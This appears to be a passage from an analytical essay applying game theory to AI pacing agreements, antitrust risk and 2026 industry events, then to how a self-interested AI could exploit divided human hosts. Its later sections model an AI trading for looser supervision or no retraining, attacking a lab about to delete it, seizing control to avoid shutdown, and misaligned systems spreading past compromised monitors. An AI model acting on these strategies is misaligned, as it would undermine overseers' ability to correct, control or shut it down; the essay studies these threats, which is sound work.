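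Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise accepted at home. The threat of punishment can deter voluntary defection but does much less to prevent involuntary defection, because the government that made the promise doesn't control the outcome.

Divisions at home can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed". American negotiators sometimes asked their counterparts to press them harder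 on oil imports, which would make no sense if the United States were one player.

### Two laboratories, a government and a foreign rival

An example with invented numbers shows how the two levels connect. Two laboratories get 3 each if both pace their development and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so the game so far is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now add two costs. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree among themselves to limit competition, and a court might see a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Let T be the cost that each laboratory expects from this if both pace. The government can also impose a penalty, F, on any laboratory that races. One laboratory's payoffs are then:

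| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It paces** | 3 − T | 0 |
| **It races** | 4 − F | 1 − F |

Joint pacing is an equilibrium only if 3 − T is at least 4 − F, so F must exceed T by at least 1. If a laboratory sees a 10 percent chance of a judgment that would cost it 5, T is 0.5 and F must be at least 1.5. American antitrust plaintiffs can claim triple damages. If that raises the judgment to 15, T is 1.5 and F must be at least 2.5.

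An antitrust waiver would reduce T to zero, but it would not stop the race by itself. Without a penalty, a laboratory gets 4 by racing against a rival that paces and only 3 by pacing too, so F would still have to be at least 1. A penalty alone could stop the race, because if the government orders each laboratory to slow down, the laboratories have less need to agree with each other, and T should fall as well.

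A penalty that is slightly too small stops only one of the two laboratories from racing. Suppose the antitrust risk T is 0.5 and the penalty F is 1.2. A laboratory prefers to pace if its rival races, because racing too would give it −0.2. But if its rival paces, it gets 2.8 by racing and only 2.5 by pacing. In equilibrium, therefore, exactly one of them races. Without the antitrust risk, the same penalty would have led both to pace.

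The government gains 2 by imposing the penalty but loses 5 if a foreign rival keeps racing while domestic laboratories slow down. If it puts the chance of that at *q*, its expected payoff is 2 − 5*q*, so it imposes the penalty only if *q* is below 40 percent.

### How foreign inspections change what laboratories do

Suppose that T is 0.5, the planned penalty is 2, and the government thinks the foreign rival is 50 percent likely to keep racing. The government expects to lose 0.5 by imposing the penalty, so it does nothing, and the laboratories race and get 1 each. If better verification lowers that estimate to 30 percent, the government expects to gain 0.5 and imposes the penalty. Both laboratories then pace and get 2.5 each. They switch because their government has changed its belief about another country, without any change in their technology or their views on safety.

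The inspections don't have to be very good. Suppose they never accuse an innocent rival, and the government starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is racing. The inspections then need to catch a racing rival more than one third of the time. If they catch one 60 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the government's estimate to 29 percent, which is low enough for it to act. At 30 percent, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 41 percent, and the government still won't act.

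A more hawkish legislature would require better inspections. If the government would lose 10 instead of 5 when the rival keeps racing, it acts only when the chance that the rival is racing is below 20 percent, and inspections must catch a racing rival at least three quarters of the time. The hawks win their country a stricter agreement if the rival would accept such inspections, but if it would accept a detection rate of at most 60 percent, they prevent an agreement that a less hawkish legislature could have had.

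The rival has to judge American promises too. Suppose it will slow down only if it thinks American laboratories are less than 40 percent likely to keep racing. A president promises that the laboratories will limit their pace under a voluntary agreement with each other. Congress is 80 percent likely to support the agreement, and a court is 30 percent likely to strike it down as a breach of antitrust law. If these risks are independent, the promise has a 56 percent chance of surviving both. That leaves a 44 percent chance that the laboratories keep racing, so the rival refuses. Without the court case, the chance would be 20 percent and the rival would accept. If Congress or a court did block the agreement, the American side's failure to keep its promise would be involuntary defection, since the president and the laboratories may have meant what they said.

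Companies can foresee these decisions and lobby over them. In the example, each laboratory gets 1.5 more when the government imposes the penalty, so it would spend up to that much lobbying for it, although it would prefer its rival to pay for the campaign. A chip supplier that earns more from a race has the opposite interest. If the government puts the chance of foreign racing at 30 percent, the supplier can prevent the penalty by persuading it that the chance is 40 percent, without disputing the dangers of AI.

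### The call to slow down

In September 2026, real companies and governments faced most of these choices at once. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. The heads of the largest laboratories spoke out 51 days before the midterm elections. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session to act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal.

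On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt to training. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

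He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get ongoing access to a laboratory, much like that of an employee, and check whether it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Their AI companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
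- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

A laboratory can take the first step alone. The second step exposes it to T, and the third depends on what governments believe about one another.

The other three leading laboratories responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

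They had commercial reasons to hesitate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that slows down alone risks losing investors to its rivals. OpenAI gave up going public that year because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. But the companies also had a political reason to agree. Berkowitz suggests endorsing a slowdown may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In the example, a laboratory that expects a very large F later has good reason to support a moderate one now.

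Amodei's timetable contains a difficulty. He hoped that slowing down would buy an extra year or two for safety research. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the second step could buy at most half a year. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from the third step, which Amodei himself expected to be hard. (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which could lengthen the lead.)

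### Antitrust law and the White House

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had also written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

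President Trump resisted, arguing that AI needed no regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called this view foolish. His administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In the example, this concern corresponds to a high *q* or a large loss if the foreign rival keeps racing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

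A laboratory that asks for a rule but refuses to slow down without one may still sincerely want the rule. With no penalty in place, each laboratory in the example does better by racing, even though each would gain 2 if both paced.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that slower improvements could harm paid subscribers.

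The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. They point out that no government agency had compelled the companies to slow down. As Stan notes, they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

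Public promises are one of the main ways that laboratories wanting to pace together can reassure each other, but each promise gives plaintiffs more evidence of an agreement. Even if the suit fails, it could affect whether the laboratories pace. If it leads a laboratory to put the chance of a judgment costing 5 at 30 percent instead of 10 percent, T rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A penalty of 2 would then leave one laboratory racing, where before it would have made both pace.

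On September 29, Trump brought the heads of the companies to the White House. He and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

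This compromise was convenient for a president playing both a domestic and a foreign game, because it gave worried voters a response before the midterms without weakening the US in its contest with China. But the reported terms concern oversight, not speed, and a voluntary accord leaves F at or near zero. It probably doesn't help the companies much in court either, because it doesn't compel them to do anything. Its main value for pacing may be indirect. Audits make cheating easier to detect, and the chance that the government will make the accord binding gives laboratories some reason to act as if F were already above zero.

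### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics thought the companies mainly wanted protection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Noah also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

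In the example, each laboratory gains 2 when both pace instead of racing, but the payoffs don't show where the gain comes from. It could all come from a lower risk of disaster, which would benefit nearly everyone. It could also come from agreeing to spend less on research while charging customers the same prices, which is the kind of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent. The laboratories would behave identically in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a modeller has to add customers as a group with their own payoffs, and smaller competitors as players.

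Smaller competitors could suffer most from badly designed rules. If evaluators and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a laboratory with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a newcomer with $40 million would spend half. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would avoid much of this. (The figures are invented.)

The waiver may also matter less than either side suggested. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a legal analysis by Miller, concludes that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. If so, T is lower for some kinds of cooperation than the companies feared, which weakens the case for an exemption but also removes one excuse for not cooperating. However, the example needs companies to agree on how fast to improve competing products, which is presumably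 harder to defend than sharing the results of safety tests.

### From words to conduct

Endorsing a slowdown is easy, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what a company will do. Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to be willing to slow down. A willing rival would endorse a slowdown 95 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 90 percent of the time, because the endorsement is good publicity. An endorsement would then raise the laboratory's estimate only from 40 to 41 percent. But if willing rivals would delay an expensive training run 60 percent of the time and unwilling ones only 15 percent, seeing a delay would raise the estimate from 40 to 73 percent.

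That matters only in some games. In the example without a penalty, a laboratory races whatever it believes about its rival. But if it fears a disaster enough to value racing alone at 2 instead of 4, the game becomes a stag hunt, ignoring antitrust costs. The laboratory then paces if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pace. It would still race after the endorsement, but would pace after the delay.

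Musk's and Hassabis's posts committed their companies to nothing specific. Altman promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had also done several things that were more costly than a post:

- **OpenAI paused training.** In September it stopped training and testing its most capable model in order to strengthen safety and security. OpenAI later said that this had carried a real competitive cost, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).
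- **Anthropic let outsiders in.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from evaluators with a high level of access to the company.
- **Both published sensitive measurements.** Anthropic reported how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI published figures on the progress of its models since GPT-3.5.
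- **Anthropic delayed a training run.** On November 30, about ten days after its shares began trading, it postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 凤凰网 reported.

The payoffs in the example don't easily explain OpenAI's pause, because a laboratory that stops alone goes from 1 to 0. Perhaps OpenAI expected to lose more than that by racing, which would be understandable after its own agents had attacked other systems. A modeller could represent this by lowering the payoff from racing even when F is zero. But OpenAI also complained that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards. A company that pauses once to its own disadvantage may be less willing to do so again.

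The evaluators could reduce that uncertainty, but their first results show how hard it is to inform the public without informing competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Rivals learn something useful from such a report only if they trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

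Anthropic's measurements are better evidence of openness than of restraint. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company would expect the numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated on pacing, so outsiders could later use them as a baseline to check whether Anthropic had slowed down.

The six-week delay is the clearest change in speed, but it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted. Its effect also depends on the other laboratories. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one laboratory can lead its rivals to speed up.

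Amodei argues that voluntary steps might still spread through a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes in *Part 2*, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, this adds a reward, R, for pacing. Joint pacing is then an equilibrium if F + R is at least 1 + T, so with no penalty and T at 0.5, the reward must be at least 1.5. Reputation alone may not be enough to provide that, especially if a company earns the reward by standing out, because the reward would shrink as others copied it. The reward could still lower the penalty that a government needs to impose.

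Amodei seems to accept that voluntary steps are not enough. In *Part 2* he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing ever better AI without human control), and pacing the frontier. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

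### Limits on capability

In late November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower score means better prediction. Each laboratory would adopt common limits and promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

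On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone outside the laboratory judges its safeguards, but nearly right if each laboratory judges its own, because the laboratory most eager to race would also be the quickest to approve its own safeguards.

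Any such limits would have to come soon to matter. 凤凰网 reported that scores on OpenAI's published scale had fallen less than 0.10 from GPT-3.5's 0.99 by the end of 2025, and then fell to 0.73 for an unreleased model in 2026. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that this measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

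A limit on this measure alone could therefore leave laboratories a way to keep racing. Suppose a laboratory can stay within the limit and get 3.6 by racing through reinforcement learning while its rival paces. It incurs no penalty and prefers 3.6 to the 3 it would get by pacing, so raising F from 2 to 20 would not change its choice. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover reinforcement learning too, or evaluators inside the laboratory would have to watch for it.

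The form of the limit also affects who benefits. Suppose one laboratory has a capability of 100 and another 90, and each gains 10 a month, so the leader is a month ahead. A speed limit of 5 a month keeps the gap at 10 but doubles the lead to two months. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader after one month, and the follower catches up a month later. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf thinks, its proposed speed limits could protect its lead, while OpenAI's ceilings would help OpenAI catch up. The two companies therefore have a reason to disagree about the form of the limit, even if both sincerely want to slow down.

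Limits that each laboratory sets for itself might carry less antitrust risk than a joint agreement. But the consumers in California already argue that matching public statements amount to an agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now published several more such statements.

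## Put the AI back among divided humans

In the argument over pacing, AI was mostly something companies and governments bargained about. An AI with aims of its own could join the bargaining. It could offer its services to whichever laboratory asked for least in return, or attack one company and leave the rest to wonder whether they were next. Neither move makes sense against humanity as a single player, which cannot underbid itself or abandon one of its members. Dividing humanity into several players usually weakens its bargaining position, but can also make it harder to defeat.

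### Rival hosts

An AI needs a host, meaning a company or state that supplies its computing power and electricity and lets it run.

**Illustration 1 (invented numbers).** An AI and one host can create 100 together and nothing apart. If they bargain as equals, each gets 50. If a second host that could do the job just as well joins them, the total is still 100, because the AI needs only one host.

Suppose the AI has agreed to keep 90 and give the first host 10. The second host has nothing, so it offers to work for 5. The first replies by asking for 2. As long as one host gets anything, the other can undercut it, so the bidding ends only when the AI keeps all 100. In game theory, the core of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving and dealing among themselves. Here the core contains only the division in which the AI keeps everything and the hosts get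 nothing.

The Shapley value is more favorable to the hosts. It gives each player the average amount that player adds across all possible joining orders. The AI adds nothing if it joins first, since it has no host yet, and 100 if it joins second or third, so its value is two thirds of 100. A host adds 100 only in the one order out of six where it joins right after the AI and before its rival.

| | AI gets | Each host gets |
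|---|---|---|
| **One host, equal bargaining** | 50 | 50 |
| **Two rival hosts, core** | 100 | 0 |
| **Two rival hosts, Shapley value** | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| **Two hosts bargaining as one** | 50 | 25 |
| **Two hosts, and the AI needs both** | 33.3 | 33.3 |

When the AI can change hosts quickly and cheaply, the core is a better guide than the Shapley value to how joint gains will be divided. Economists often treat the Shapley value as a fair way to divide those gains, but it can also serve as a rough estimate of the actual division when moving is slow and each host keeps some control over the AI.

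In the last row, one host might own the chips and the other the power station. Either host can then block the deal, so the AI and the two hosts bargain as equals and get a third each. The hosts together get 66.7, and would get less if they merged into one bargainer. A modeller therefore has to check whether the hosts can replace each other before concluding that human division helps the AI.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a more general version of the result for rival hosts. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. If the groups differ, the weaker ones limit how much the AI has to offer. Suppose three hosts would be left with 20, 40 and 60 if they refused to deal. The AI can deal with the first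 and need not leave it with more than 40, because the second would accept a deal that left it with that much.

Mohseni concludes that such hosts end up worse off than they were before AI existed. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a host without a deal loses something to the AI, for example because the AI outbids it for land and energy. If the AI left alone any host that refused a deal, competition would only return hosts to where they were before AI.

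Hosts can also bid more than the AI is worth to them. Suppose each host would lose 30 if its rival got the AI, perhaps because the rival would use it against them. Winning is then worth 130 to each host, 100 from the AI plus the 30 it avoids losing. The hosts bid up to 130 and both end up at −30, although they could have turned the AI away and had 0. Saklakov mentions this kind of contest, "an auction for the AGI's allegiance", but does not model it. He worries that an AI with no reason to attack humanity as a whole might gain one from a faction's offer.

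Instead of money, a host could offer the AI looser supervision or a promise not to retrain it, and people outside the deal would then bear part of the risk. This is another form of the laboratories' race, except that the AI now receives the gains.

Competition among AIs helps the hosts. With two AIs and one host, the core gives the host everything. With two of each, any split is in the core as long as both pairs use the same one. But Mohseni points out that competition cannot push the human share above what human help adds. An AI that could produce 90 percent of its output alone would give up at most 10 percent of the resources for human help, however many AIs were bidding. If people need a third of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, 10 percent is too little. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party, and the hosts would then face no competition among AIs.

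### Independent defenders

**Illustration 2 (invented numbers).** An attack brings an AI 5000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Peace is worth 3000, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Against a single human defender, the attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, so it is worth 3000 on average and the AI is indifferent between attack and peace. If the AI must beat two independent defenders, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The attack is then worth 1800 on average, and the AI does better by choosing peace.

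The gain disappears if whatever defeats one defender is certain to defeat the other. This could happen if two companies run the same security software or rent machines from the same supplier. If there is an even chance that they share such a weakness, the gain is half as large.

| What the AI has to do | Chance of success | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Beat one defender** | 60% | 3000 |
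| **Beat two independent defenders** | 36% | 1800 |
| **Beat two that have an even chance of sharing a weakness** | 48% | 2400 |
| **Beat two that certainly share a weakness** | 60% | 3000 |
| **Beat either one of two** | 84% | 4200 |

The last row is the dangerous case because an AI that needs only one country in which to keep running does not have to defeat every government, and each extra government gives it another chance. A second defender therefore helps only if the AI must defeat both to succeed.

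The table also assumes that adding a second defender doesn't weaken the first. Each defender may be weaker than a single one would be if the two have to share one budget. If the AI's chance of beating each one rises from 60 to 80 percent, its chance of beating both is 64 percent, and the attack is worth 3200. Splitting a fixed budget between two defenders deters this AI only if its chance of beating each one stays below about 77 percent.

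AI systems that guard against other AI systems are an obvious candidate for a shared weakness. Mohseni models a population in which well-behaved AIs leave part of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything unless a monitor catches them. If the monitors come from the same population, monitoring gets worse as misaligned systems spread. Suppose well-behaved AIs give up 20 percent of their resources and misaligned ones lose an average of 50 percent when the monitors are honest. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below 60 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. If that average loss is only 25 percent, the tipping point falls to 20 percent. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this problem if they were good enough at catching misaligned systems.

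Separate defenders can also frighten an AI into attacking. In Saklakov's model, an AI that faced a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period would give up as much as 48.75 periods of reward to seize control. Suppose two hosts can each switch it off, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The risk almost doubles, and the same formula raises the price the AI would pay to about 65 periods. If a shutdown needed both hosts to agree, the risk would fall to 0.01 percent, and the AI would not seize control even if doing so cost it nothing. (The same scare would probably move both hosts, so the real risk would be higher than that.)

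Saklakov suggests that governments might monitor off-switches jointly, but a switch that two hosts must agree to use is harder to use in an emergency. If each host independently recognises a real danger 90 percent of the time, at least one of them will do so 99 percent of the time, but both will do so only 81 percent of the time. Saklakov's AI also always wins when it attacks, so in his model a second host can only provoke it. A model that tests whether two hosts are safer than one has to allow for a second host making an attack harder to win as well as giving the AI more to fear.

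### How a divided side loses

So far the AI has attacked all its opponents or none. An attacker that expects to face them together may prefer to divide and conquer, defeating or exploiting them separately. Some theorists assume this preference in their models. In *The Foundations of Political Realism*, Poulshock (2019) assumes that an agent would rather have five rivals with one unit of power each than one rival with five. In his formula, an agent with five units of its own is two thirds better off facing the five small rivals. This assumption does not explain why the five would stay divided.

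Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, examine the harm disunity does and why people tolerate it. The victims in their model are workers, including some artists, actors and writers who are already losing income to AI, and people in other jobs who may lose income later. The opponent is a movement of people who want to deploy AI without restrictions. The AI itself is therefore not a player, but the same calculations would apply to an AI with human allies.

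Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, and the parts fight one battle at a time along a line. The winner of a battle pushes the front forward by one place, and the war ends when one side has no ground left. Let *m* be the number of parts in the movement that wants restrictions, *n* the number on the other side, and *s* the other side's total strength compared with the movement's. The movement's odds in each battle are *n* to *s* × *m*. If *k* is *s* × *m* ÷ *n*, its chance of winning the war is

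(1 − *k*^*m*) ÷ (1 − *k*^(*m* + *n*)).

(If *k* is exactly 1, the chance is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*).) With ten parts on the other side, the formula gives:

| | Movement united | In two parts | In four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other side four times as strong** | 60% | 39% | 0.8% |
| **Both sides equally strong** | 90% | 96% | 97% |

Against a strong opponent, a movement split into four parts wins only 38 percent of its battles, while a united one wins 71 percent. A little division helps against an opponent of equal strength, because a united movement has no reserves and is defeated if it loses the first battle. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough.

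The movement's 60 percent chance also depends on the other side being divided. If both sides united, the chance would be only 20 percent. Rivalry between AI companies makes them race, but it also makes them easier for everyone else to resist.

Each member gives up *c* once to unite, and gains *b* every year afterwards if they win. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that yearly benefit is worth 19.5*b* today. Against the stronger opponent, uniting two parts into one raises the chance of victory by 21 percentage points, so a member should be willing to give up about 4.2 years' benefit for it. An impatient member who discounts at 50 percent would give up only a third of a year's benefit.

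Impatience is one of five reasons Park and Tegmark give for why members wait and see. Some members underestimate what they stand to lose, and some expect to gain if the other side wins. The last two reasons are opposite mistakes about the opponent's strength. A complacent member who thinks the sides are equal calculates that uniting would *lower* the chance of victory from 96 to 90 percent, and would refuse even if uniting required no sacrifice. A defeatist who thinks the opponent is twenty times as strong sees almost no chance of victory either way, and would give up less than four days' benefit to unite. Campaigners who use frightening claims to counter complacency can therefore make members defeatist instead.

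This model also requires everyone's consent for greater unity, which is unrealistic in two ways. One member who hopes to profit from AI can veto the whole coalition. The model also assumes that nobody can benefit from unity without contributing to it, but in a real campaign the temptation to do so could be the biggest obstacle.

Park and Tegmark's evidence consists of cases that fit their account. In 2022 many digital artists thought fears of AI art were exaggerated, but within a year it had improved enough to take work from them. In an older case, the packaging industry set up an anti-littering group, Keep America Beautiful, which ran advertisements asking individuals to clean up. This separated environmentalists who wanted to do that from those who wanted less packaging. These cases show that division can benefit a powerful opponent, but they do not test the formula, and Park and Tegmark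 describe them only as preliminary support.

### Why a sensible bystander may stay out

Bystanders can fail to help even if they are patient and know exactly what joint defence is worth. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) explains why, using a model with one attacker and two possible victims. The attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each victim, but the victims know only that it would gain at least as much from the first as from the second.

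The attacker decides whether to strike the first victim, which then surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second victim sees this and decides whether to join in. Unless the two have fought together, the attacker can then turn on the second. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker beats a lone defender 80 percent of the time and a pair 20 percent of the time, and fighting costs a victim 40 percent of what it would lose by being conquered. If conquest costs a victim 100, its expected losses are:

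- 100 if it surrenders;
- 80 + 40 = 120 if it fights alone;
- 20 + 40 = 60 if the two fight together.

Suppose first that everyone knows the attacker's plans. The second victim knows it is next and would lose 100 by waiting but only 60 by joining the fight, so it joins. The first victim can count on this help, so it fights. An attacker with two targets therefore faces both at once. It can take them one at a time without resistance only if the second victim is unsure whether it is a target.

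If the second victim puts the chance that it is next at φ, waiting costs it 100φ on average. Joining costs 60, so it joins only if φ is above 60 percent. In general,

belief threshold = chance that the attacker beats the pair + (cost of fighting ÷ loss from conquest),

which is 0.2 + 0.4 here. Below the threshold the second victim stays out, and the first surrenders because it would have to fight alone.

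How worried should the second victim be after seeing the first attack? Let *c* be the attacker's cost per attack, on a scale where the most valuable possible conquest is worth 1, and let the two values be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If the attacker expects surrender, it strikes the first victim whenever that victim is worth more than *c*, which has a probability of 1 − *c*². It goes on to the second if that one is also worth more than *c*, with a probability of (1 − *c*)². Dividing the second figure by the first gives

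φ = (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*).

As the cost of an attack rises, seeing one gives the second victim less reason to fear. At a cost of 0.25, φ is exactly 60 percent. The table shows what happens above and below that cost.

| Cost of an attack | φ | Second victim | Chance of an attack on the first | Chance of an attack on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 82% | Joins | 50% | 50% |
| **0.22** | 64% | Joins | 0% | 0% |
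| **0.26** | 59% | Stays out | 93% | 55% |
| **0.50** | 33% | Stays out | 75% | 25% |

Raising the cost of aggression slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, changes the outcome from complete peace to almost certain attack. At 0.22, the two targets stand together, and no attacker can profit from fighting both. At 0.26, the second target concludes that anyone willing to bear such a high cost must have a particular reason to want the first, so it stays out.

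The jump depends partly on which of two equilibria the victims play. Che and colleagues assume here that the victims divide whenever division is an equilibrium. At a cost of 0.26 or 0.50, joint resistance is also an equilibrium, and the victims would deter every attack if they expected each other to resist. But the jump also appears when the victims resist only some of the time.

The paper uses historical examples, such as the Munich Agreement of 1938 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and does not discuss AI, but its logic carries over fairly well. Suppose an AI with a long record of good behaviour disables one laboratory that was about to delete it. Other laboratories could easily conclude that it acted in self-defence and would leave them alone, because a better record makes the first attack look more exceptional.

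Che and colleagues also find that victims are harder to keep divided when their fates are closely linked. If the attacker always valued both victims equally, the first attack would prove to the second victim that it was next. Companies that run copies of the same model are probably close to this case, since whatever led one copy to attack its host may be present in the others. An AI that exists in only one place, or that each company has trained differently, could more easily present an attack as a dispute with one company alone.

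### The price of standing together

Sharing information sometimes solves the problem of uncertainty. If the attack cost is 0.50 and the victims learn exactly what the attacker wants, the second victim joins whenever it is a target, so it is safe. The chance of an attack on the first victim falls from 75 to 50 percent, because the attacker can strike only when it has no interest in the second.

At a cost of 0.20, the same information does harm. If the second victim doesn't know whether it is also a target, it is worried enough to join the first, and nobody attacks. Once it knows that the attacker wants only the first victim, it stays out, and the attacker can strike without facing both. This happens 32 percent of the time. So when companies agree to report AI incidents to each other, a report showing that an attack was aimed at only one of them may leave that company without allies.

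The reports also have to be believable. Che and colleagues assume that public messages about the attacker's motives are truthful, but a real victim wants help whether or not anyone else is in danger, and will tend to describe any attack as the start of a wider campaign. An outside investigator would be more credible, but would need access to systems that companies prefer to keep secret.

A mutual-aid commitment works even if the second victim stays optimistic, because it penalizes staying out. At an attack cost of 0.50, the second victim expects to lose 33 by waiting and 60 by joining. A penalty of more than 27 for refusing to help would make it join, and an attacker that foresaw this would not attack. If an attacker miscalculates and attacks anyway, the second victim must accept a loss of 60 to avoid one it had reason to estimate at 33, so its government or shareholders will be tempted to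 look for a way out of the commitment.

Partial alliances can leave those outside them worse off. Suppose the second victim has another ally that will help it later with a probability of one half. Its expected loss if the attacker turns on it falls from 100 to 80, so it will help the first victim only if it thinks it is more than 75 percent likely to be next. If the later help is certain, the second victim gains nothing by helping now. Che and colleagues see something like this in Ukraine's position outside NATO while many of its neighbours were inside, though they do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the war.

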